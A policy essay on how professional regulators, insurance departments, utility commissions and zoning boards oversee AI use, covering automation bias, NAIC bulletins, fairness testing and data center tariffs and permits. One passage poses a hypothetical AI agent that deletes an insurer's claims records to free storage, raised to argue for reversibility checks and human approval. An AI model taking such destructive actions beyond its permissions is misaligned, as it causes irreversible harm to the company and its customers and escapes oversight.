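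Training in AI doesn't seem to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six written cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% with the unaltered advice and 73% in the group given errors.

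Defenders of professional licensing can fairly reply that nobody in these experiments risked a career. A doctor who might lose a license, or a solicitor who must answer to a judge, has a much stronger reason to read carefully, and neither study tested the effect of that pressure. But the errors in both studies were far more common than they would be in a decent commercial product, and people probably watch less closely for rare errors.

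English lawyers provide a rough test of whether personal responsibility limits the misuse of AI, because theirs was clear long before AI arrived. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, covering inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* recounts how Pinsent Masons, a large firm with a reputation to protect, misled the High Court with material from an AI system and then referred itself to the SRA. Its letters had twice misquoted insolvency legislation. In the United States, Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to a bankruptcy court that a filing contained several AI errors.

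Liability didn't make these firms check well enough. These cases can't show how many errors it prevented, since a mistake that a solicitor catches never reaches a judge. Liability also seems to have encouraged solicitors to admit mistakes. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) notes that several reported themselves to the SRA after relying on misleading AI output. A British immigration tribunal has warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be referred to the SRA. In August 2026 the SRA issued a formal warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which tells solicitors to check what they submit to courts and to supervise the work they do for clients, according to O'Boyle (2026).

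Personal liability probably works better in court than in a clinic. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up a suspicious citation, and the judge can check it too. Nobody has a similar role when a doctor approves an AI's treatment plan, and a patient who gets worse may blame the illness. This may partly explain why regulators have dozens of reports about lawyers and apparently no public disciplinary case about a doctor. The threat of discipline will do little to prevent careless approvals if professionals don't expect anyone to discover them.

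Some rules even reward cursory review of AI output. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains that California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A busy clinic can therefore avoid the notice by having a licensed provider glance at each message, leaving the patient with neither a careful review nor a warning that AI wrote the text.

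Garfield's lawyers now rarely change what the system produces, which led Young to tell Thomas that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Young could be right, because a person who edits a correct document can introduce an error. But lawyers who had stopped reading closely would also make few changes.

The SRA could find out whether Garfield's lawyers make few changes because the system is accurate or because they miss its errors. It could ask Garfield to slip known errors into a sample of documents and report how many its lawyers catch. If they catch nearly all of them, the low rate of changes is good evidence that the system is accurate. If they miss many, the check gives Garfield's clients little protection, and the SRA should require a better one before it lets the firm check only a sample.

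## How do insurance regulators oversee the AI that insurers use?

Unlike a medical board, an insurance department licenses the company that uses the AI, so it can demand records showing, for instance, how often a model wrongly rejected claims. Wisconsin OCI's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from that state's insurance commissioner, describes insurers using AI at every stage of their business, including marketing, pricing, claims and fraud detection.

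### The certificate of authority

An insurer may not sell policies in a state without a certificate of authority, the license that the state's insurance department grants after reviewing the company's capital, managers and business plans. Congress has largely left insurance to the states, so a national insurer needs at least one certificate in each state. The department continues to oversee the insurer for as long as it does business in the state.

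A car insurer needs no new permission to start using a model that flags suspicious claims for investigation. But the insurance department can demand the model's records, or open a market conduct examination (an inspection of how the insurer treats its customers) and check a sample of flagged claims to see how many were genuine. If it finds that the insurer broke the law, it can order the company to stop using the model, reopen the claims and pay a fine. If the insurer refuses to provide its records, the department can suspend its certificate of authority.

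Regulators look more closely at prices. Car and home insurers generally have to file their rates, and in many states the insurance department must approve them before insurers can charge them. In the 2010s Maryland's regulator rejected an Allstate plan for pricing car insurance because it judged the method discriminatory. Life insurers mostly don't need approval for their premiums, and rate review doesn't cover models used to detect fraud.

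Insurance regulators can examine insurers and revoke their certificates of authority, but both powers have practical weaknesses. Full examinations may be years apart. Complaints often prompt examinations in between, but a customer who gets a high quote has no way of knowing that a model produced it, and so may not complain. Revoking a certificate would hurt the policyholders that the certificate is meant to protect, so departments rely mostly on orders, fines and settlements.

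### The 2023 model bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) brings together the states' chief insurance regulators. It drafts model laws and bulletins, which take effect only in states that adopt them. It adopted a model bulletin on AI on December 4, 2023, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Less than three months later, Connecticut became the third state to issue its own version.

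Under the bulletin, each insurer should write and maintain an AI systems program ("AIS Program"). The program names the people responsible for AI, up to the board or senior management. It explains how the company tests its models before and after they go into use, and how it checks the models and data it buys. The controls should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

The program's main purpose is to prevent "adverse consumer outcomes". The term covers only decisions that harm a customer and also violate an insurance standard, so a poor but lawful decision does not count.

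The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC 25* creates no new offense. It rests partly on the state's existing law against unfair insurance practices, which already sets standards for investigating and settling claims. An insurer therefore does not break the law merely by lacking a written program. But if its model then denies valid claims, the department can punish the denials, and the missing program will make them much harder to excuse. Wisconsin OCI also lists the documents it may request in an examination, so insurers there know in advance what they would have to produce.

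States can make their versions of the NAIC bulletin stricter. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that Connecticut added an annual certification that the NAIC's text lacks. Signing a certification each year takes little effort, and it requires someone at the company to check that the program exists.

By early 2026, about half the states had adopted the bulletin. Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, puts the number at 23 states and Washington, D.C. The exact count depends on which state actions qualify. For example, the NAIC's list of state actions also links to a 2022 California bulletin on racial bias, which predates the model text.

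### The examiners' questionnaire

The bulletin specified what insurers should keep on file but gave examiners no common set of questions. The NAIC drafted a set called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and by August 2026 had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. An examiner adds the supplement to an inspection that the state already has the power to carry out. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

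Version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for public comment in September 2026, has four exhibits. It appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, the number of models that affect customers or have a material effect on finances, and a list of the models |
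| B | Its AIS Program, including who runs it, how the company tests models and how it oversees vendors |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, such as its version, developer, limitations, last test date and any action regulators have taken over it |
| D | Which of about two dozen kinds of data the model uses, from driving behavior to voice analysis and social media, and who supplied them |

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI. For the car insurer with the fraud model, the examiner would probably go on to Exhibit C. If the insurer last tested the model in 2024 and has installed two new versions since, the examiner will see that in the answers. The insurance examiners' questions address software updates better than California's driverless car rules do.

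The weak point is that insurers decide which of their own models are high-risk. Regulators can ask how an insurer decided, and in Exhibit A they can set their own threshold for what counts as material. But "materiality" here means a dollar amount large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. If a claims model wrongly denied $2,000 to each of 300 people, the $600,000 total would hardly affect a large insurer, even though the loss would matter a great deal to many of those people. Exhibit A works reasonably well here because it counts models with a direct effect on consumers separately. Exhibit C works less well because the insurer sets the risk criteria, and regulators expect it to consider materiality when doing so.

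### The pilot and the industry's objections

The pilot ran from March to September 2026. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) listed ten participating states, and California and Louisiana brought the total to twelve. The states focused on insurers based in their own state and could rewrite the questions. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, some added the supplement to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. This flexibility made the pilot easy to join but the answers hard to compare across states.

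Insurers raised objections before the pilot began. The NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025) includes minutes of a November 2025 discussion in which David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked whether the pilot would be mandatory. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, answered that the NAIC could not compel any state to take part. Insurers had less choice than states, because the participating states picked the companies, and a company in the middle of an examination can't easily decline to answer.

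LaCosta Wix of America's Health Insurance Plans, another trade group, asked whether an insurer operating in several states might face several commissioners at once. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, replied that companies could use the document to audit themselves, which didn't really answer the question. The later drafts address it a little better, because an insurer can point to answers it has already given another state, and the second state may accept them if they are still current.

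Snyder also said the industry saw no need for a model law on AI and preferred further guidance. Humphreys responded that the pilot might reveal gaps that would inform the discussion of such a law. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, feared that postponing the model law would delay specific rights for customers, above all the right to review and correct the information a model used about them. This seems to be the most important objection on either side, because the supplement does not help a customer whose record is wrong.

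In response to industry comments, regulators removed requests for consumer complaint information from Exhibit A, though they said they still considered that information important. In version 5.0, insurers explain how they track complaints about AI but need not report how many they have received, which would have been more useful to an examiner.

### What the pilot found

The NAIC has published more about the questionnaire than about the insurers. The pilot revealed confusion over what counted as material and how an AI model differs from the larger system containing it. Version 5.0 defines these terms, and regulators now explicitly ask for the list of models, a request that earlier drafts only implied.

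The pilot also covered generalized linear models, statistical formulas that insurers have used in pricing for decades. Version 5.0 treats them as machine learning and counts them in separate columns. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported a broadening of the pilot's scope that September. Including these models makes sense because a simple formula fed with a bad proxy for race can overcharge people just as a neural network can, though an actuary may find it odd to call such an old method AI.

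The companies' answers are confidential under each state's examination law. There are decent reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and security, but it means outsiders can't tell how many insurers had tested their models properly. The states could publish a few totals without naming companies, such as the share of high-risk models that insurers had tested in the past year.

The NAIC planned to revise the supplement twice more and consider adopting version 7.0 at its Fall National Meeting in November 2026. It is unclear whether the members adopted it. The vote matters less than a vote on a statute would, because the supplement is optional even if adopted, and 12 states had already used drafts of it under their ordinary powers.

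### When the AI can act

At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said that insurers' most consistent answer when asked how they control AI was that a human is in the loop. He had mostly heard this in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

Imsirovic suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. An insurer with no example raises the same doubt as Garfield's lawyers, who rarely change anything. Imsirovic also considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

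AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, need different controls. An agent might route a claim, request documents and issue the payment before anyone has looked at the claim. Imsirovic said that insurers still use agents mainly in pilots and for low-stakes work, but that the tools are spreading quickly elsewhere. In research Imsirovic cited by the UK AI Security Institute with the Bank of England, the number of servers that let agents execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

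Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. A person can correct the chatbot's error, but the company might never recover from losing its records. Exhibit B includes a question about reversibility, but the issue deserves more attention than a single line in a long form.

Imsirovic's presentation also gave a reason to examine more than the model. When the UK institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% with no retraining. An insurer could keep the same model and still greatly increase the risk by giving it more attempts, better tools or wider permissions. An examiner who records only the model's name and version would miss these changes.

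Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed firmer requirements. Insurers would have to test AI in underwriting and claims continually and have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. A halt mechanism works only if someone notices the problem in time. For payments and deletions, it would be safer to deny the agent permission and have a person approve each one.

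California has asked insurers about their AI, their controls and their vendors, and will use the answers, due on December 30, 2026, to decide whether it needs further safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state will also require insurers to assess how AI could affect their own finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

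### Colorado's regulation and New York's letter

Colorado can demand more because its legislature told the insurance commissioner to act. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. Outside data might include credit history, shopping habits or social media. Under the law, discrimination is unfair when the data correlate with a protected trait, people with that trait get disproportionately bad outcomes, and the difference is larger than the insurance risk reasonably explains.

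The commissioner's first regulation under this law took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and Colorado extended it to private car insurance and health insurance in October 2025. An insurer must put its board in charge of a written framework, keep an inventory of its models and report to the state every year. Much of this resembles the NAIC's bulletin, but Colorado's rule is binding. An insurer that skips a required step has broken it even if no customer has suffered, and the penalties can extend to the insurer's certificate of authority.

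Testing rules have taken longer than governance rules because regulators must agree on how large a difference between groups is too large, which is much harder than requiring a committee. Colorado's insurance division published a draft testing method for life insurers in September 2023, and it was still a draft when the governance rule expanded two years later.

New York's Department of Financial Services addressed insurers' use of AI in a circular letter, which explains how the department interprets existing law. It proposed the letter in January 2024 and issued the final version that July. The proposal already called for governance protocols and fairness testing (Bailey, 2024, *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*). The letter covers pricing and underwriting (the decision whether to insure someone, and on what terms) across all kinds of insurance, whereas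 Colorado has proceeded one kind at a time.

Under New York's letter, an insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must find a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Even with such a reason, it must look for another variable or method that would meet its business needs with less discrimination.

An insurer could argue in court that the department has misread the law, though that argument would be harder to make against a regulation like Colorado's. Few insurers will want to make it against the department that licenses them, so the letter is probably stronger in practice than its legal status suggests, at least for insurers that plan to stay in New York.

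### A worked test for unfair differences

Suppose a life insurer's model decides on 9,000 applications. Group A is the comparison group and Group B is a protected group. The figures are invented.

| Applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200 of 8,000 (90%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 8 points |
| Under 60 | 6,580 of 7,000 (94%) | 637 of 700 (91%) | 3 points |
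| 60 and over | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 183 of 300 (61%) | 1 point |

One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Here it is 82 ÷ 90, or 0.91. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the model passes easily by that standard.

Colorado's 2023 draft used a different threshold, calling for further testing if the gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. The eight-point gap in this sample is more than seven times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance, and the model fails. How bad the result looks also depends on the measure. Group B's approval rate is 9% lower than Group A's, but its members are 80% more likely to be turned down (18% against 10%).

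The raw gap doesn't account for age, which legitimately affects the price and availability of life insurance. In this example, 30% of Group B's applicants are 60 or over, compared with 12.5% of Group A's. If Group A had Group B's mix of ages, its approval rate would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 62, or 84.4%. Age therefore accounts for 5.6 points of the gap. Age doesn't explain the other 2.4 points, which are below Colorado's proposed threshold.

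An insurer could cheat, or fool itself, when choosing what to adjust for. Suppose it adjusted for a "lifestyle score" based on shopping data instead of age. If the score closely tracked membership of Group B, the adjustment would make the gap disappear without making the model any fairer. The test therefore loses most of its value if the regulator leaves the choice to the insurer. Colorado's draft dealt with this by permitting adjustments only for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy.

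The insurer also has to know who belongs to each group, and life insurers rarely ask applicants about race. Colorado's draft relied on a statistical method that estimates race from a person's names and address. Errors in that estimate tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If one in five of the people assigned to Group B belonged to Group A, and were approved at Group A's rate, the measured approval rate for Group B would be 83.6%, and the raw gap would appear to be 6.4 points instead of eight. A result just under the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

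New York's last step could still matter for the unexplained 2.4 points. If dropping one variable would halve them and leave the insurer's mortality predictions almost as accurate, the insurer would have trouble defending the variable. An insurer that only has to meet a single pass mark has no reason to look for such a variable.

### Vendors without an insurance license

Many insurers buy scores, data and whole models from outside companies that hold no insurance license. These vendors are a small part of the wider problem of unlicensed AI developers. An insurance regulator can order an insurer to stop using a vendor's score, but it generally can't examine the vendor or order it to fix the score.

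Regulators have so far worked around this by holding the insurer responsible. Under the NAIC's bulletin, an insurer should investigate its vendors and seek contract terms that allow audits and require cooperation with regulators. New York's letter adds that an insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's word that its product doesn't discriminate, or use the vendor's trade secrets as an excuse for giving a rejected customer a vague explanation.

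A large insurer can negotiate contract terms by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Imsirovic told the working group that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls inside the company. The vendor can also change how a model behaves without the insurer changing anything. If 40 insurers use the same score, one fault affects the customers of all 40, but each insurer sees only its own dependence on the vendor.

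In spring 2026 the NAIC was advancing a plan for a registry of vendors that supply AI models and data to insurers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The registry would show regulators which outside products insurers use. Silverstein, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, noted that regulators discussed revisions to the framework in March. The draft that the NAIC released for comment covered only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home insurance. It did not yet cover claims models or any health or life insurance.

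The draft drew 11 comment letters, and the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) summarizes their main complaints. Some objected that vendors would have to certify compliance that they can't control. That is a fair point, because the same score can be harmless or discriminatory depending on how an insurer uses it. A vendor could instead certify facts about its own product, such as the data it used and the tests it ran. Others complained that the draft duplicated existing state filings and left confidentiality uncertain when vendors filed in several states.

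Commenters also questioned whether registration would be voluntary, given the restrictions on use that could follow. If insurers can't use an unregistered model, registration is in effect a license. A licensing requirement may be the right outcome, but the NAIC should openly call it one, because a state would probably need clear legal authority to impose it. There is a precedent, since most states already license advisory organizations, which pool insurers' loss data and help them set rates.

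The last complaint, which seems right, was that the draft needed an objective definition of a "material change". A vendor may retrain a model every month, and reports on every small adjustment would overwhelm the regulator. The vendor could instead run each new version on a fixed set of sample customers and notify the state when more than an agreed share of their scores changed by at least a set amount. Regulators hoped to have the framework ready for possible adoption at the same Fall meeting as the supplement, but the outcome is also unclear.

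## What can utility commissions and zoning boards require of AI data centers?

The AI vendors that insurance regulators cannot examine still need data centers to run their models. A large data center uses land, water and as much electricity as a city, and often burns gas or diesel on site. In the United States, a different public body usually decides on each of these.

| What the site needs | Who usually decides | Typical conditions |
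|---|---|---|
| Land | City council, county board or zoning board | Distance from homes, noise limits, building height |
| Air emissions from turbines and backup generators | State environmental agency or local health department | Pollution controls, emission limits, monitoring |
| Water | Local water utility, and in many states an agency that controls large withdrawals from rivers and wells | Maximum volume, payment for new pipes, treatment of wastewater |
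| Electricity | The utility, on terms that the state utility commission approves | Minimum payments, contract length, collateral |

Often nobody oversees the whole project. Oregon's participants at a January roundtable said it was not yet clear which agency was "in charge", according to a summary by NARUC (2026), the national association of utility regulators.

Some supporters and some opponents of data centers want a single reviewer for them. In Minnesota, a coalition that includes at least one major data center company has pressed for the utility commission to decide on siting, water and emissions on a fixed timetable, largely to get past local opposition. In Virginia, opponents want the commission to have a similar power so that it can refuse some data centers. Both commissions objected, and Minnesota's pointed out that no state utility commission oversees data center siting. Their objections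 are reasonable, because their staff know how to set electricity rates but have little experience weighing neighborhood noise complaints.

### A zoning dispute in Missouri

Zoning law may allow a data center outright on industrial land, forbid it, or allow it only with a conditional use permit. If the project needs this permit, the developer files a site plan, neighbors speak at a hearing, and the council or zoning board votes. The approval might limit noise at the property line or the hours for testing backup generators. Constitutional law limits what a city can demand in return for approval.

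In 2025 the developer CRG applied for a conditional use permit to build a data center on about 440 acres in St. Charles, Missouri, near wells that supply the city's drinking water. Residents objected to the risk to the water and to the secrecy about which company would use the data center, and CRG withdrew the application in August. The city council then passed a one-year moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers that gives a government time to write rules for them.

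The moratorium settled the dispute without setting any conditions on how a data center should operate. It was blunt but fairly sensible for a city that had no rules ready and didn't know who the tenant would be.

Knowing the tenant's name would have helped less than it seems. Unlike a doctor's license, which belongs to the doctor, a conditional use permit usually stays with the land when the owner or tenant changes. A city could approve a building for one AI company and later find another company's models running there under the same permit.

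### What a large-load tariff contains

A utility recovers the cost of a new substation or power plant over decades, from whoever is still a customer. If a data center asks for 200 megawatts and leaves after three years, households and shops may have to pay for equipment they never needed. Large-load tariffs exist mainly to prevent this.

The most common protection, according to NARUC, is a minimum charge, which makes the customer pay for a set share of the power it has reserved even if it uses less. Contract terms and exit fees keep the customer from avoiding the charge by leaving. AEP Ohio's tariff, which regulators elsewhere often cite, requires a contract of at least eight years. A customer that wants to leave after that must give three years' notice or pay three years of minimum charges. Many tariffs also have a ramp schedule, which sets how much power the customer must take, or pay for,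 in each of the early years.

An exit fee is worth little if the customer has gone bankrupt, so utilities also ask for collateral, with the amount often based on the customer's credit rating. Louisiana, whose regulators remembered cryptocurrency operations that would "disappear in the middle of the night", makes large customers finance all the new power plants and related equipment they need.

Most states find it harder to decide who should pay for grid upgrades. Regulators can easily charge a data center's owner for a line that runs only to the data center. But a stronger regional transmission line also serves other customers, and Oregon's regulators found it very difficult to work out how much of the cost one new customer had caused.

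Some tariffs let the utility interrupt supply when power is short, usually in exchange for a lower rate. Cryptocurrency miners often accept these terms, but participants at the roundtable described AI and cloud data centers as "essentially unwilling". A 2025 Texas law makes large customers share in power cuts during shortages, and the state's regulators are working on rules that could connect flexible customers sooner. Training a model should tolerate interruptions better than running a chatbot service does, because the company can save its progress and resume later, although idle chips are expensive in either case.

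### A bill for power the site does not use

In November 2025, Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a minimum charge based on 80% of contracted capacity. A data center that contracts for 200 megawatts would pay for 160 if it used only 100, and for 180 if it used 180. The minimum applies to the charge for reserving capacity, and the customer would pay separately for the energy it consumes.

At a hypothetical price of $15 per kilowatt per month, the minimum charge is $2.4 million a month. Without the minimum, a site using 100 megawatts would pay $1.5 million a month, so the 60 megawatts it pays for but doesn't use cost $10.8 million a year. If AEP Ohio's exit rule also applied, leaving without notice would cost another $86.4 million.

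Virginia's tariff sets a higher minimum for transmission and distribution (85%) than for generation (65%), because a utility can sell spare electricity to someone else but can't easily move a power line. The same site would pay for 170 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 130 megawatts of generation.

These sums would worry a small company but are minor for a successful AI business. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (cited in Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). At that rate, the yearly charge for 60 unused megawatts is about what one working megawatt brings in each year. Delaying the whole 200-megawatt site by a month would cost roughly $170 million to $200 million in revenue. An AI company therefore has good reason to accept almost any tariff that gets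 it connected sooner.

### Pennsylvania's guidance and Wisconsin's order

Pennsylvania's final model tariff, released in May 2026, is voluntary. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026) describes it as guidance for utilities, which still have to file their own tariffs. The model tariff covers customers above 50 megawatts individually or 100 megawatts in aggregate. It calls for collateral, minimum contract terms and exit provisions. Under it, utilities should finish connection studies within six months and publish information about the requests they receive.

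The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's order, *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), records disagreement over the thresholds. The state's consumer advocate wanted a 25-megawatt threshold for the larger utilities. PPL and FirstEnergy, both utilities, suggested 200 megawatts, partly to spare ordinary factories. Another utility, PECO, wanted the 50-megawatt threshold to apply to groups of sites too, so that companies couldn't avoid the terms by splitting up a project.

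The Commission kept its original thresholds, which leave the gap PECO was worried about: two separate sites of 49 megawatts each fall just below both. A utility may apply the terms to smaller customers, but the consumer advocate warned that this discretion could tempt utilities to offer favorable deals. A company can't get under the threshold by generating some of its own power, because the Commission counts the site's whole demand.

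Wisconsin's decision of April 24, 2026 applied to one utility, We Energies, and had more force. The state's commission lowered the utility's proposed threshold from 500 megawatts to 100 and extended the minimum initial term to 15 years. It also removed an option that would have let data centers pay only 75% of the cost of certain power plants, so they must now pay all of it. The commission ordered more reporting on the utility's agreements with data centers and created a way to adjust the terms later.

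The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026) also explains that if the commissioners had rejected the tariff, the data centers would have received electricity anyway, without the new protections. Utilities have a duty to serve customers in their territory who pay the approved rates and meet the technical terms. A utility commission that rejects a tariff may therefore only make the terms easier for the data center, whereas California's DMV can keep a driverless car off the road by denying a permit.

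Minnesota's commission has somewhat more control over individual projects. According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process*, the utility must submit its agreement with each very large customer, and the commissioners can approve, deny or modify it after public comment. This review is more like a specific permit than the tariff is. The commissioners' conditions are meant to secure reasonable rates and serve the public interest, but the second aim is probably limited to matters related to electricity, since that is the subject of the process.

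### Do the tariffs work?

By March 31, 2026, American regulators had approved 51 tariffs and service rules for large customers, and another 26 were awaiting a decision, together covering 36 states. These figures come from *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, by Lindemann and Haynes (2026), whose organizations maintain a national database. Regulators approved 29 of the 51 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. A later count in Martucci (2026), *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, reached 264 by August 17, but it can't be compared with the 51 approvals because it counts filings.

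The clearest effect so far is on requests for power. After AEP Ohio began demanding serious financial commitments, its queue fell from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Many of the requests that left the queue would probably never have become data centers, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever they get power first. Removing them still helps, because a utility that plans for them may build too much.

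Other utilities and states are adopting similar measures to discourage speculation. But Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, notes that how utilities profit complicates this. A regulated utility generally earns a return on what it builds, which gives it a reason to believe optimistic forecasts. The stricter terms have not driven away all large customers. In November 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

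There is much less evidence on household bills. One participant at the NARUC roundtable noted that no state had yet tested these protections over the 10 to 15 years they are supposed to last. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report funded by a data center trade group, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after the first data center arrived. That finding doesn't show whether a tariff would have prevented the increase. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without a tariff. California's utilities commission must report by January 1, 2027 on whether data centers are shifting costs to other customers, which may at least show how large the problem is there.

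### The Memphis air permit

The AI company xAI started running its Colossus data center in southwest Memphis before it had an air permit. It used more than 30 temporary gas turbines, which the Shelby County Health Department treated as exempt for up to 364 days. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and one resident told the local air pollution board that the county already had an F rating for ozone.

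On July 2, 2025, the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Images showed 24 turbines on the site at the time. The permit required xAI to install the best available pollution controls by September 1 and keep emissions below set limits (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). The controls included selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical reaction to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The permit expires on January 2, 2027.

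The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed two weeks later on behalf of two groups, the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green. It argued that xAI had been running the temporary turbines illegally and that the department should therefore have delayed the permit for the permanent ones. On December 15 the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal.

The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that the removal of the temporary turbines counted in xAI's favor. A lawyer for the company called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the health department's lawyers said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department that such turbines needed no permit. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer for the groups that appealed, complained to the Memphis Flyer that the board had dismissed the case without considering the law.

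In January 2026, the EPA said that temporary turbines do need permits if their emissions exceed certain thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). This badly weakened the department's position, but the board had already ruled and the temporary turbines were gone. The permit remained in force, and its pollution controls benefit people living nearby, but they came after xAI had used the exemption to start early. Biber and Ruhl's point about exemptions applies here, since the department had little means of supervising turbines it had decided needed no permit.

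### Across the state line

xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026, alleging that the company had built and operated 27 turbines illegally. Regulators' emails later showed 59 turbines, and the number of unpermitted turbines peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*. By July the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes.

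The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that AI innovation and national security would suffer if Colossus 2 lost its electricity. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok, the chatbot xAI trains there, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The lawsuit was about air pollution, not how Grok behaves, and the model came up as a reason to keep the turbines running.

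Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19. She had not yet decided whether xAI had broken the law, according to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's own attempt to have the case dismissed also failed.

Meanwhile, SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). As in Memphis, the company had power before it got a permit. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld that permit, which covers 41 permanent turbines, after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

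Texas gives AI data centers a legal way to avoid most of the wait. State regulators let them start up gas turbines under a permit that dry cleaners commonly use, with no public notice or environmental review, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. This is in effect a general permit, which seems unsuitable for something as risky as a power plant beside someone's home.

### Governing the building and governing the AI

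None of these tariffs, zoning decisions or air permits sets conditions on the models that run on site, and no well-known example elsewhere does either. Wisconsin's commission says it does not regulate the operation of data centers.

Rules about electricity use can affect how companies train AI models. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025) describes a tariff that requires customers to avoid swings in demand that destabilize the grid's frequency. Training a large model can cause such swings, because thousands of chips may work at full power and then pause together to exchange results. To comply, a company might have to install batteries or change its training software. But the rule would apply in the same way whatever the model does, including deceiving its users.

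The approvals affect where AI companies build and how soon. If one place imposes strict terms, some of the computing capacity will probably go elsewhere. xAI could draw electricity for a Memphis data center from turbines in Mississippi. Oregon regulators have seen some developers move toward customer-owned utilities, which have more freedom in handling requests for power.

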